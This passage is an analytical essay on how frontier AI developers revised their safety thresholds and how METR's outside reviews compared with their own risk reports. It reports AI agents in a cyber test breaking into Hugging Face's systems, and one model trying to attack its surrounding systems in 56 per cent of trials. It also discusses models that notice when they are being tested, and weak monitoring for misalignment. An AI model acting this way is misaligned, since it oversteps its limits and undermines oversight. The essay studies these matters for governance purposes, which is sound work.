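In February, Anthropic removed the lower threshold and kept a version of the higher one. Under the old policy, if a model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new policy only recommends that the industry make such a case, and only at the higher threshold.

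Two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This difficulty is a good reason to improve the threshold, but a poor reason to replace it with one that is much further away. Some of the old protection survived, because Version 3.0 added a separate category for AI systems that could sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic must report on these. I would still call the removal drift, because Anthropic published no evidence that automating junior research had become less risky.

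Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years in one would mean growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The pace of any other year is

pace = ln(S) / ln(9)

where S is that year's growth in effective compute. Suppose AI doubles the speed at which methods improve, so they become nine times as efficient instead of three. If computing power still triples, effective compute grows 27-fold and the pace is only 1.5. To reach 2 without extra computing power, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

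Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, also changed the baseline. The pace must now be at least twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. For example, if people had once reached 1.5 times the 2018–2024 pace without much help from AI, the threshold would rise from 2 to 3 times the 2018–2024 pace.

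Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual pace because further improvements had become harder, and AI tools restored it. AI would have doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise have been, but the overall pace would not have risen. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants to detect the start of a loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue.

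The July version is broader in one way, since it lets Anthropic declare the threshold crossed based on the acceleration it expects, before that acceleration shows up in its data. Anthropic did so on 10 November 2026, in a filing to investors quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A company that had rewritten the threshold only to avoid crossing it would be unlikely to declare it crossed four months later, so I am not confident that the July revision was drift. But the crossing requires much less of Anthropic than it would have under the old policy. Anthropic does not have to stop, but it does have to carry out plans such as security research, detailed records of its AI development and an outside review of its Risk Reports.

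### The biological-weapons threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, a model would cross it if it could significantly help a group such as a moderately funded team of experts make a weapon capable of damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. Since a revision in May 2026, the model must be able to replace the rare human expertise needed, so that a well-funded team could design and use the weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. But the weapon now only has to be capable of damage comparable to that of Covid-19.

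The revision lowered the level of harm a model must enable to cross the threshold, but raised the level of ability it must have. A model that helped experts make a weapon as deadly as Covid-19, but no deadlier, would not have crossed the old threshold but could cross the new one. A model that greatly speeds up the work of a team with its own specialist might stay below the new threshold, even though it could have crossed the old one.

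Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. Since the change makes the threshold stricter in some ways and looser in others, recalibration is a more plausible description than drift, although Anthropic cites no new evidence in its short explanation in the policy. Like OpenAI, Anthropic suggests a fixed baseline, which protects the threshold from future drift. Anthropic's baseline is a world in which the best available models date from 2023.

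Anthropic also changed who can review its Risk Reports and who can read them in full. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic narrowed the group with access to the completely unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information.

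### OpenAI's rewrite and its unfinished revision

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its framework removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities it tracks and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research. The company now tracks only abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria and needed a broader response from society. OpenAI based this argument on the framework's purpose and didn't claim to have found that models were less persuasive than it had feared, so removing persuasion was closer to drift than to recalibration.

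Legal requirements in California and the European Union have since led OpenAI to cover part of this topic again. The separate *Frontier Governance Framework* it wrote to meet them includes harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The document also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the level in OpenAI's own framework.

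Under the rewritten Preparedness Framework, if a model reached a Critical threshold, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that these safeguards did not exist yet. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

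On 18 August 2026, after finding that its model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework. OpenAI published a separate account of its safeguards in November, but it does not seem to have published a revised framework by early December.

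OpenAI's new safeguards slowed training and raised computing costs. It paused one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. A company looking for an easy standard would probably not have adopted these safeguards. But OpenAI decided what a Critical model needed when it already had one it wanted to release, which is when a lenient standard is most tempting. Whether the revision is drift will depend on what OpenAI requires of the next Critical model.

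### Google DeepMind and xAI

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has both loosened and tightened its thresholds since it published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The first version gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its lower threshold for automated research. The February 2025 revision replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which leaves the company more room for judgement. The September 2025 revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

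A framework with numbers can still be weak. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 let a model pass if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to say things they do not believe. Another limit required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions, which a developer can achieve just by training the model to refuse.

### Thresholds that depend on competitors

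*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to a baseline, such as what competitors' models already make possible. If a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, a developer may prevent little harm by refusing to release its own, but every developer can make this argument about the others.

Suppose expected harm from AI is 100 units a year, and each of three firms promises never to add more than 10 per cent to the existing level. The first firm's release raises the total to 110, the second's to 121 and the third's to 133. After each firm releases one more model, the total is 177, a rise of 77 per cent, although every firm has kept its promise. If the firms had all measured against the original 100 and shared one allowance of 10 units, the first release would have used it up.

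Under a clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared.

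Staying stricter than a competitor prevents a race to the bottom only if firms can judge each other's safeguards accurately. If each firm underestimates the other's safeguards, both can keep weakening their own while believing they are the stricter one. Suppose two firms' safeguards both score 80 out of 100, each firm underestimates the other's score by 10%, and each is willing to relax until it thinks it is only one point stricter. The first firm estimates the second's score at 72 and relaxes to 73. The second then estimates the first's score at about 66 and relaxes to 67, after which the first estimates the second's at 60 and relaxes to 61.

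Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This comparison is part of the ordinary review, and the framework does not explicitly require OpenAI to announce how much it affected the decision.

Anthropic used to commit to strong safeguards by default and reserve the right to weaken them if competitors did not keep up. Since February 2026 it has committed to weaker safeguards by default and promised more in certain situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it promises to delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk, it promises to match them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has a close competitor with poor safeguards, which it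 considers likely. If it then relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

Google DeepMind has said since February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework went further by reserving its most serious risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might stay below that level if a competitor's model could enable the same scenario.

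### Frameworks without a stated risk tolerance

The changes described so far were to capability thresholds and safeguards. Developers have rarely had to change a risk threshold, because few have stated one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, and gave them scores of 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices found in the 12 frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent.

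The companies generally did not give a numerical risk threshold. Most also did not specify a level of ability at which they would pause development, though METR found some condition for a halt in eight of 12 frameworks.

A numerical limit would make drift easier to recognise. If Anthropic had promised to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models below one in 10,000, it would have had to explain whether the safeguards in version 3.0 still met that limit, and people could have disputed its estimate. Instead, they could compare the old and new wording, but neither version stated how much risk Anthropic would accept.

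## How AI developers' own measurements compare with outside reviews

A developer that never changes its thresholds still has to measure its models against them. For a long time, outsiders had little to compare those measurements with because companies kept the best evidence private. That changed somewhat in 2026, when METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports with access to unpublished material. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's evidence or public wording made the case look better than it was. Developers don't always measure in their own favour, though. In the same year, OpenAI gave one of its models the company's most serious rating based on its own tests.

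### How elicitation changes a reading

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out its abilities. Testers can tell the model to reason in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), or let it try several times and count the best attempt (best-of-N). They can also give it better software tools and more time, or test a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.

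Small improvements on each step of a long task can greatly increase a model's chance of completing it. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the attack in about 11 per cent of its attempts (0.8¹⁰). If better tools raise its success on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the attack in about 60 per cent. A developer with a threshold at 50 per cent would place the same model below the threshold with the original tools and above it with the better ones.

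Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look safer than it is, since a tester cannot draw out an ability the model lacks. The main error that makes a model look more dangerous than it is is contamination, where the model's training data included a test's questions and answers.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests during the first year of its policy had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models, and it began tracking such gaps. Its public account gave no estimate of how much higher the scores would have been with these techniques. Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tests specified in its policy with tasks it considered better, although under one reading of the policy it should have updated the text first. These shortfalls are old and involved much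 weaker models, but they occurred even though Anthropic wanted to test well, and outsiders learned of them because the company chose to publish them.

### The February survey

By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to measure how close its models were to automating its own research. On 10 February it admitted that it had needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower threshold for this ability. It did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it also published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work.

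Anthropic's first Risk Report, also from February, concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) published a review of that part of the report. Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because it had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse and badly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results, which matters more in a small survey.

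METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, but a model that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it could also be dangerous.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of what had happened since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Anthropic had therefore reached a sound conclusion from evidence that could not support it, and the same evidence might have looked equally reassuring with a more dangerous model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the planned changes.

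### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long and covers February to July, on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and rated the risk from automated research as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic gave this rating with less conviction than before, and that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. New models solve nearly all of a saturated test, so it cannot distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one.

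Outside testers also have trouble measuring AI capabilities. METR often measures a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The Decoder reported that METR could not give a precise figure for Claude Mythos Preview because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

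Anthropic's revised threshold concerned the pace of progress, which the company has to compare with an earlier baseline. METR read a different version of the report from the one the public read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor of just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

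The calculated factor was 1.97, and it would have reached 2 if the baseline pace had been only 1.5 per cent slower. If the baseline pace had been 10 per cent faster, the factor would have been 1.79. The public statement that the factor was below 2 was accurate, but many readers would have pictured something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. It also considered it plausible that the company had crossed its automated-research threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not.

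METR's assessment was close to that of Anthropic's researchers. There was a larger gap between what the company wrote privately and what it published. This resembles the gap between the FDA's files on antidepressants and what journals published about the drugs, though it is much smaller and Anthropic let an outsider see both versions.

In the same month, OpenAI had treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. If Anthropic had applied the same rule, its private estimate would have been enough to treat its own threshold as crossed in August.

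### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a second document on the same day, about how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR data including figures on model training, computing power and staff numbers, forecasts for a future model, and test scores for unreleased models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

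The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The index is Anthropic's version of one designed by Epoch AI, a research group. METR plotted each model's score against the date it became available and compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it used the date when most Anthropic employees got access. If the average score had risen by 10 points per year before October 2025 and 19 points per year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9.

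| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An outside evaluator therefore faces the same problem as the developer with five defensible test set-ups. METR published the range of results, which a company with a product to release has less reason to do. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the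 later increase look larger than it was. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so it is a weaker measure of open-ended research.

The threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher described trying many more ideas because coding an experiment no longer took a day or two, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

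These numbers show why people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is crossed only if the pace is at least double both the fastest earlier pace and the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and the actual pace about 1.67 times that. On this simple reading, METR's central figures would meet the first condition but not the second. However, progress without AI might have slowed as improvements became harder to find, in which case AI would have contributed more.

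In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be true even if the company is progressing only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

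rate of improvement in methods = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

so with the same computing power, researchers have to do four times as much work to double the rate, and nine times as much to triple it. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and arrives at 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to about 10, because the easiest improvements go first. That is close to the staff's figure, but her range is wide and staff had voted in the polls with emoji, so the match is weak evidence. From the public part of METR's assessment, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

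Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and point out where a redaction mattered. It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster.

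### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic's position changed within two weeks. On 26 October it applied to sell shares to the public, and it warned in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. It also said there that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

On 2 November, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company now wrote that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The company also admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened.

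METR's two documents came out three days later. On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment announcing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. It also removed the statement that no current model exceeded the threshold.

A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic had a sensible reason to rely on forecasts, because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will add its precautions late. But Anthropic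 had redacted material from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models, and did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Outsiders know that Anthropic judged itself to have crossed the threshold, but they cannot tell whether it should have reached that judgement in July.

It is unclear how much METR influenced the change. Anthropic must have seen METR's text before publication to redact it, so the company probably knew the conclusions when it wrote at least the last version. It also had lawyers checking the prospectus, since investors can sue over misleading statements there. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

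In the almost four months between 15 July and the determination, METR examined new Anthropic models before their release, but these were different exercises. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks and said it had not tried to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic could edit both summaries, though METR approved the final text.

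### The review of the misalignment section

The August Risk Report also covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Against its own interest, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low and disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the filters that block help with known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

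Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

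METR agreed with Anthropic's safety assessment because the models had limited capabilities, not because their safeguards were strong. That conclusion needs rechecking as models improve, whereas one based on strong safeguards would probably hold for longer.

The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so METR could find weak arguments but not anything the company had left out of both versions. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, but METR said that the company made no cuts, and that METR changed some details after the company's comments but none of its conclusions.

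### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI rated Astra without waiting for an outside reviewer to disagree with it. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

The evidence in the account OpenAI published that day starts with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included information about older flaws, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with much less output. In one attack, it used two previously unknown flaws.

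Experts then had Astra target a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file in the browser. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI's elicitation was fairly strong. Its published results come from the version of Astra for vetted security teams, which can do more cyber work than the ordinary version. A test of the ordinary version would have measured Astra's refusals as well as its abilities, and the score would probably have been lower.

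OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to attacks on "many" well-defended critical systems without human help, but its public account describes only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have justified a lower rating by arguing that two systems were not many, or that 20 flaws in a single program were too narrow a sample, but it chose the higher one. However, its account does not include an outside reviewer's verdict on the rating, although it had promised in August to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

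### The pause and the release

Before OpenAI rated Astra, agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off its normal safeguards for the test, but the break-in still happened, so it seems to have underestimated what an earlier model would do. The two-week pause in training that followed, which included Astra, gave OpenAI time to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring. Because the pause was a response to an accident, it does not show what OpenAI would have done because of a test score alone.

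In response to the score, OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules on 7 August and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Its largest training run, for a future version of Astra, was on hold until 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI warned that its new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI said this would keep some companies and public agencies from using Astra to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

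On 1 September, less than four weeks after first concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI judged from its own tests that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release and said it would make the model available soon. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried five tricks, each with an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915⁵), so OpenAI also filters requests and watches for misuse. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, researchers gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, so Astra's result is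 encouraging but doesn't prove how it would behave in real use.

The Critical rating delayed Astra's release by weeks but did not prevent it. OpenAI could release the model once it was satisfied with its own safeguards, and customers also learned from the rating that Astra was unusually powerful. Similarly, when Anthropic made its determination in November, its policy no longer required it to stop. Both companies admitted crossing a threshold when the consequences were bearable. This is consistent with an argument GovAI's reviewers described, that companies are less likely to admit a crossing when it would force a long and expensive halt. Neither case shows how a developer would interpret an ambiguous test if the result could keep its best model off the market for a year.

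### How much a few cases can show

In each of its three reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR accepted the company's conclusion about the risk but thought the evidence or the public account was too reassuring. If reviewers were equally likely to think a report too reassuring or too alarming, the first would happen all three times by chance in one case out of eight. But the reviews are not independent, since one evaluator reviewed one company, and METR exists to look for dangers that companies might miss. Much of its criticism was about weak arguments, and better arguments might have led to the same ratings.

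METR was also sometimes less worried than the developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was faster than outsiders thought. Outside reviewers can underestimate a risk when they see only released models, and METR raised its estimate when Anthropic gave it data on unreleased ones.

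Redaction makes it harder to learn from the agreement between METR and Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the redacted evidence for acceleration was stronger than the evidence it could publish. Outsiders can't test whether he is right, or whether METR read too much into ambiguous data. METR's judgment is still more credible than Anthropic's on this question, because METR does not earn money from Claude.

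A company's veto over publication can also mislead the public, even if every published review is honest. If a company invited ten reviews and blocked the three that found a high risk, the public would see only the seven that found a low one. Nothing suggests that Anthropic blocked a review, and it let METR publish criticism that made its monitoring look worse. But because Anthropic held a veto over the October review, readers cannot treat the lack of a more damning one as evidence that the risk is low.

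## Whether the experience of other industries applies to AI

METR has reviewed too few risk assessments to show how often AI developers err in their own favour, so much of the case for expecting drift rests on banks, carmakers and drug companies. The argument runs as follows:

1. In these industries, the figures that firms measured themselves drifted in the firms' favour.
2. This happened because the firms gained from a low reading, had discretion over how to measure, and ran little risk of anyone catching them.
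3. AI developers gain at least as much from a low reading, have at least as much discretion and run at least as little risk.
4. AI developers' thresholds and measurements will therefore probably drift too.

This is an argument by analogy, so its conclusion could be false, even with true premises, if AI differs from the other industries in a way that matters.

### Whether the industries are a fair sample

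Researchers tend to examine an industry's measurements closely after something has gone wrong, so failures will be overrepresented among the best-studied industries. Suppose 100 industries measure their own risks and the figures drift badly in 20 of them. If researchers study 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 80, they will find drift in 75 per cent of the industries they study, although the true share is 20 per cent.

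In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which misrepresented what they knew about smoking and climate change. They warned that AI companies may not have the same motives. They also cited pesticides, building codes and seat belts as cases in which regulation had worked well, but these give little support to self-measurement because governments imposed the rules.

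The best studies of banks and auditors largely avoid selection bias because they compare firms with themselves. The same German banks produced lower risk estimates when the estimates affected their capital requirements, and the same Gujarat audit firms reported more pollution when their pay did not depend on the plant they audited. These comparisons show that incentives changed what the firms reported, regardless of why researchers chose the industry, but they cannot show how many other industries have the same problem.

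Some of the evidence is also mixed. Larger German banks gave slightly higher risk estimates than smaller ones, company-funded drug trials did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and carmakers overstated their emissions when a higher baseline would give them an easier target. A more accurate claim is that a firm's measurements tend to shift in whichever direction benefits it, as far as its discretion allows.

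The experience of other industries is also better evidence about measurement than about thresholds, because banks, carmakers and drug companies do not set their own thresholds. JPMorgan, with its trading limit, and NASA, with its rule for turbine blades, came closest to controlling both. Both limits changed, but two cases known for a disaster or a huge loss are weak evidence. Still, an AI developer controls both its threshold and its measurements, so it has more opportunity for drift than firms in the other industries had.

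### What made the figures drift

The evidence is strongest for the effect of gain, because results changed when the assessor stood to gain more from them. Standard & Poor's ratings rose after it began charging issuers, and the gap in carbon dioxide figures widened after the EU announced binding targets. The gain does not have to be money. NASA made no profit from the shuttle but wanted to keep flying its engines.

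Discretion also mattered, since German banks underestimated risk most on new loans, where staff had room for judgement. The effect of detection is harder to isolate because the Gujarat experiment tested back-checks together with other changes. Better detection would also do little about teams that unknowingly bias their readings.

### Whether AI developers face the same pressures

Measuring a low level of risk benefits an AI developer, which can then release its model sooner and with cheaper safeguards. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that an honest estimate of the total risk would also put off investors and make policymakers ask whether these companies should exist. They are not neutral, since they think that creating superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but the incentive they describe does not depend on that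 view.

Developers also have a great deal of discretion, whereas a bank has to put its estimates into a formula that regulators wrote. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international standards for managing risk and found that the frameworks often did not explain why the company set a threshold where it did, or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm.

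Detection is so weak that developers can miss their own failures. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), for example, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody could find the problem without going back to the raw transcripts. When Anthropic searched them, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, all but 62 of them from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it.

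That disclosure also supports the objection that AI companies' staff may want accurate readings more than bankers did, because they fear the risk themselves. Leading AI developers talk about scenarios as extreme as human extinction, while a loan officer does not risk death by making an optimistic estimate. In the same report, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment.

However, worried staff can leave. Collman and colleagues mention an "exodus of the most concerned" from AI companies, but give no figures. Those who stay may fear a careless competitor more than their own model, and so may think it safer to loosen a rule to keep up. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause. NASA's officials approved the cracked blades even though they did not want to lose a crew either.

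A developer also has a reputation to protect. In Becker's formula, damage to a firm's reputation increases the penalty but not the chance of detection, and customers cannot punish a change they do not notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision told readers what had changed. In revisions with such an account, the company did not mention 30 per cent of the material changes. For another 34 per cent, it named the commitment or the general kind of commitment but did not say what had happened to it.

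By this standard, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind removed a figure of twice the 2020–2024 pace from its threshold for automated research, but announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be more interested in what they have added.

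The most interesting objection is that a developer may profit from announcing a dangerous capability, because it tells customers that the model is powerful. The Decoder described "cybersecurity hype" around Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If publicity is the only benefit of announcing a crossing and delay is the only cost, an announcement pays when

A > d × c

where A is the value of the publicity, d is the delay in weeks and c is the cost of each week. Suppose the publicity is worth $100 million and a week's delay costs $40 million. The developer gains from announcing a crossing that delays release by two weeks, but not one that delays it by three. A delay of a year would cost about $2.1 billion. The value of publicity can therefore cancel the pressure for a low reading where a crossing is cheap, but it makes little difference where a crossing would force a long halt.

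AI developers have at least as much discretion as companies in the other industries, and detection is at least as weak, but AI developers do not always gain from a low reading. The analogy suggests that drift is likely at thresholds that are burdensome to cross, but it provides no estimate of the drift's size.

### Differences between AI and the other industries

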